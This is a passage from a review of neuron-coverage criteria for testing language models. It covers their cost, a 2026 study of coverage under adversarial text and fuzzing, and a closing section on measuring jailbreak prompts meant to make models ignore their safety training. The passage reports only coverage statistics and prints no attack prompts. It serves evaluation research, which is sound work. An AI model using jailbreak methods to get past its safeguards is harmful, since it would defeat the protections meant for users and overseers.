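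- **Training ranges.** Zhou and colleagues ruled out k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage because finding each neuron's training range would mean running the model on its entire training set. The hidden states for their 8,000 queries alone took 5.2 terabytes. A tester can avoid the storage by keeping only a running minimum and maximum, but not the computing time.
- **Pairs within a layer.** NLC needs a covariance for every pair, and a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs.
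- **Pairs of inputs.** Sign-sign coverage compares test inputs two at a time, and 5,000 inputs form about 12.5 million pairs.
- **Combinations and paths.** Some criteria count every combination of several neurons, or every route through several layers, and these numbers grow exponentially.

Researchers disagree about which coverage criteria to use. Zhou and colleagues kept top-k coverage and dropped the criteria based on training ranges. Ren and colleagues, who had fine-tuned their models on particular tasks with much smaller training sets, kept the range-based criteria and dropped top-k coverage. A neuron output outside a range computed from fine-tuning data may be new for the task but common in the model's original training, so the score means something different from what it does on an image classifier.

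### The October 2026 study

Ren and colleagues studied BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and Llama, which range from 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They used four classification tasks (news topics, film reviews, matching questions and logical inference), plus translation and summarisation. The criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and a criterion based on causal links between neurons.

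The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. It started with 5,000 correctly classified texts and added 5,000 altered versions that the model misclassified. A separate run instead added 5,000 altered versions that the model still classified correctly, to distinguish the effect of errors from that of a larger test set. On the models built like GPT-2 and Llama, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with the misclassified texts and 1.9 points with the correctly classified ones. On the models built like BERT, it rose by 2.6 and 2.4 points.

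Across all criteria and model types, the errors added only 0.32 points more coverage than the harmless changes, according to the paper's summary, but the individual results average about 0.2. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does seem to respond slightly to something in the attacked texts. It may be responding to the amount of change rather than to the errors, since the attacks kept altering a text until the model failed and may have changed it more than the random noise did. The attacks replaced words and characters, and none used PGD.

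Coverage responded better to variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets made mostly of near-copies of a few texts, one the same size as the original and one larger. They expected the original set to score highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest, which held in 26 of 33 comparisons for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. On BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 83.0% for the original set, 74.6% for the larger set of near-copies and 65.7% for the smaller one. The larger set of near-copies may have scored higher than the smaller one only because of its size, but size can't explain why the original set scored higher than both.

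Their test of "sample fairness" concerns the balance of classes in a test set, not fair treatment of people. They expected 5,000 texts from two classes to score higher than 5,000 from one class, and those to score higher than 2,500 from one class. This order held in 30 of 33 cases. The size of the effect is less certain because in 29 of the 33 cases, the coverage reported for the two-class set matches that of the original set to three decimals, although two of the tasks have more than two classes. Someone may have reused the earlier figures.

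The last experiment used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 variants by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Variants that raised coverage became seeds for further changes.

| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 variants | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
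| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 s |

Neuron coverage added 15 failures, which could easily be chance, while combining the three criteria added 456, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the unguided fuzzer seems to have altered only the original texts, while the guided ones altered their saved variants again. Repeated changes move a text further from the original, which produces more errors and more wrong labels. Comparing the guided fuzzers with one that saves randomly chosen variants at the same rate would show how much of the gain comes from coverage.

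The added time also matters. At its original rate, the unguided fuzzer would need about 2,900 more variants to find another 456 failures. A small model such as BERT can probably classify that many short texts in seconds on a modern graphics card. For translation and summarisation, combining the criteria increased the drop in BLEU from 7.11% to 10.65% but took more than two hours longer.

These results mostly agree with those on image classifiers, where ordinary images also raised coverage about as much as attacked ones. The image experiments that found no benefit from coverage measured how useful the failures were for retraining, not how many the fuzzer found, so they don't contradict the fuzzing gain.

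### Coverage in safety testing

Two other studies used coverage to examine prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Zhou and colleagues began with 1,500 everyday queries. Adding 500 paraphrases of them raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 3.2% on average, while adding 500 attack prompts raised it by 15.2%. Much of the larger increase probably came from unfamiliar text, so it may not show a stronger response to failures than Ren and colleagues found. The attack prompts differed from the everyday queries in subject, style and wording, and the study did not test 500 new everyday queries for comparison. The attack prompts also raised coverage on two models without safety training, which had no safeguards to break.

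A comparison by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, supports this explanation. They measured coverage on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, starting from a set of harmful requests. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was already between 99% and 100%, so it could hardly rise. The table therefore gives the average relative increase over five criteria, including neuron coverage, top-k coverage and NLC, alongside the increase for RACC, their proposed replacement. RACC uses only the directions in the network's internal values that vary most across 100 sample harmful requests.

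| Prompts added to the set | Five older criteria | RACC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| More harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Attack prompts that succeeded | 9.6% | 7.7% |

Harmless requests raised the older scores more than twice as much as successful attacks did. That is reasonable for a measure of variety, since harmless requests differ from harmful ones, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how well a test set probes a model's safeguards. RACC avoids this largely because it was designed to measure only variation related to harmful requests. However, successful attacks raise RACC only slightly more than other harmful requests do, so it too seems to measure the subject of a prompt more than whether the model fails.

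The largest model Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024 was Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters. The RACC figures above come from models with about 7 billion parameters, though Wei and colleagues also tried their criteria on larger ones. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in models ranging from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama (7 billion), but these models also differ in design and age, and none is close in size to the leading models of 2026.
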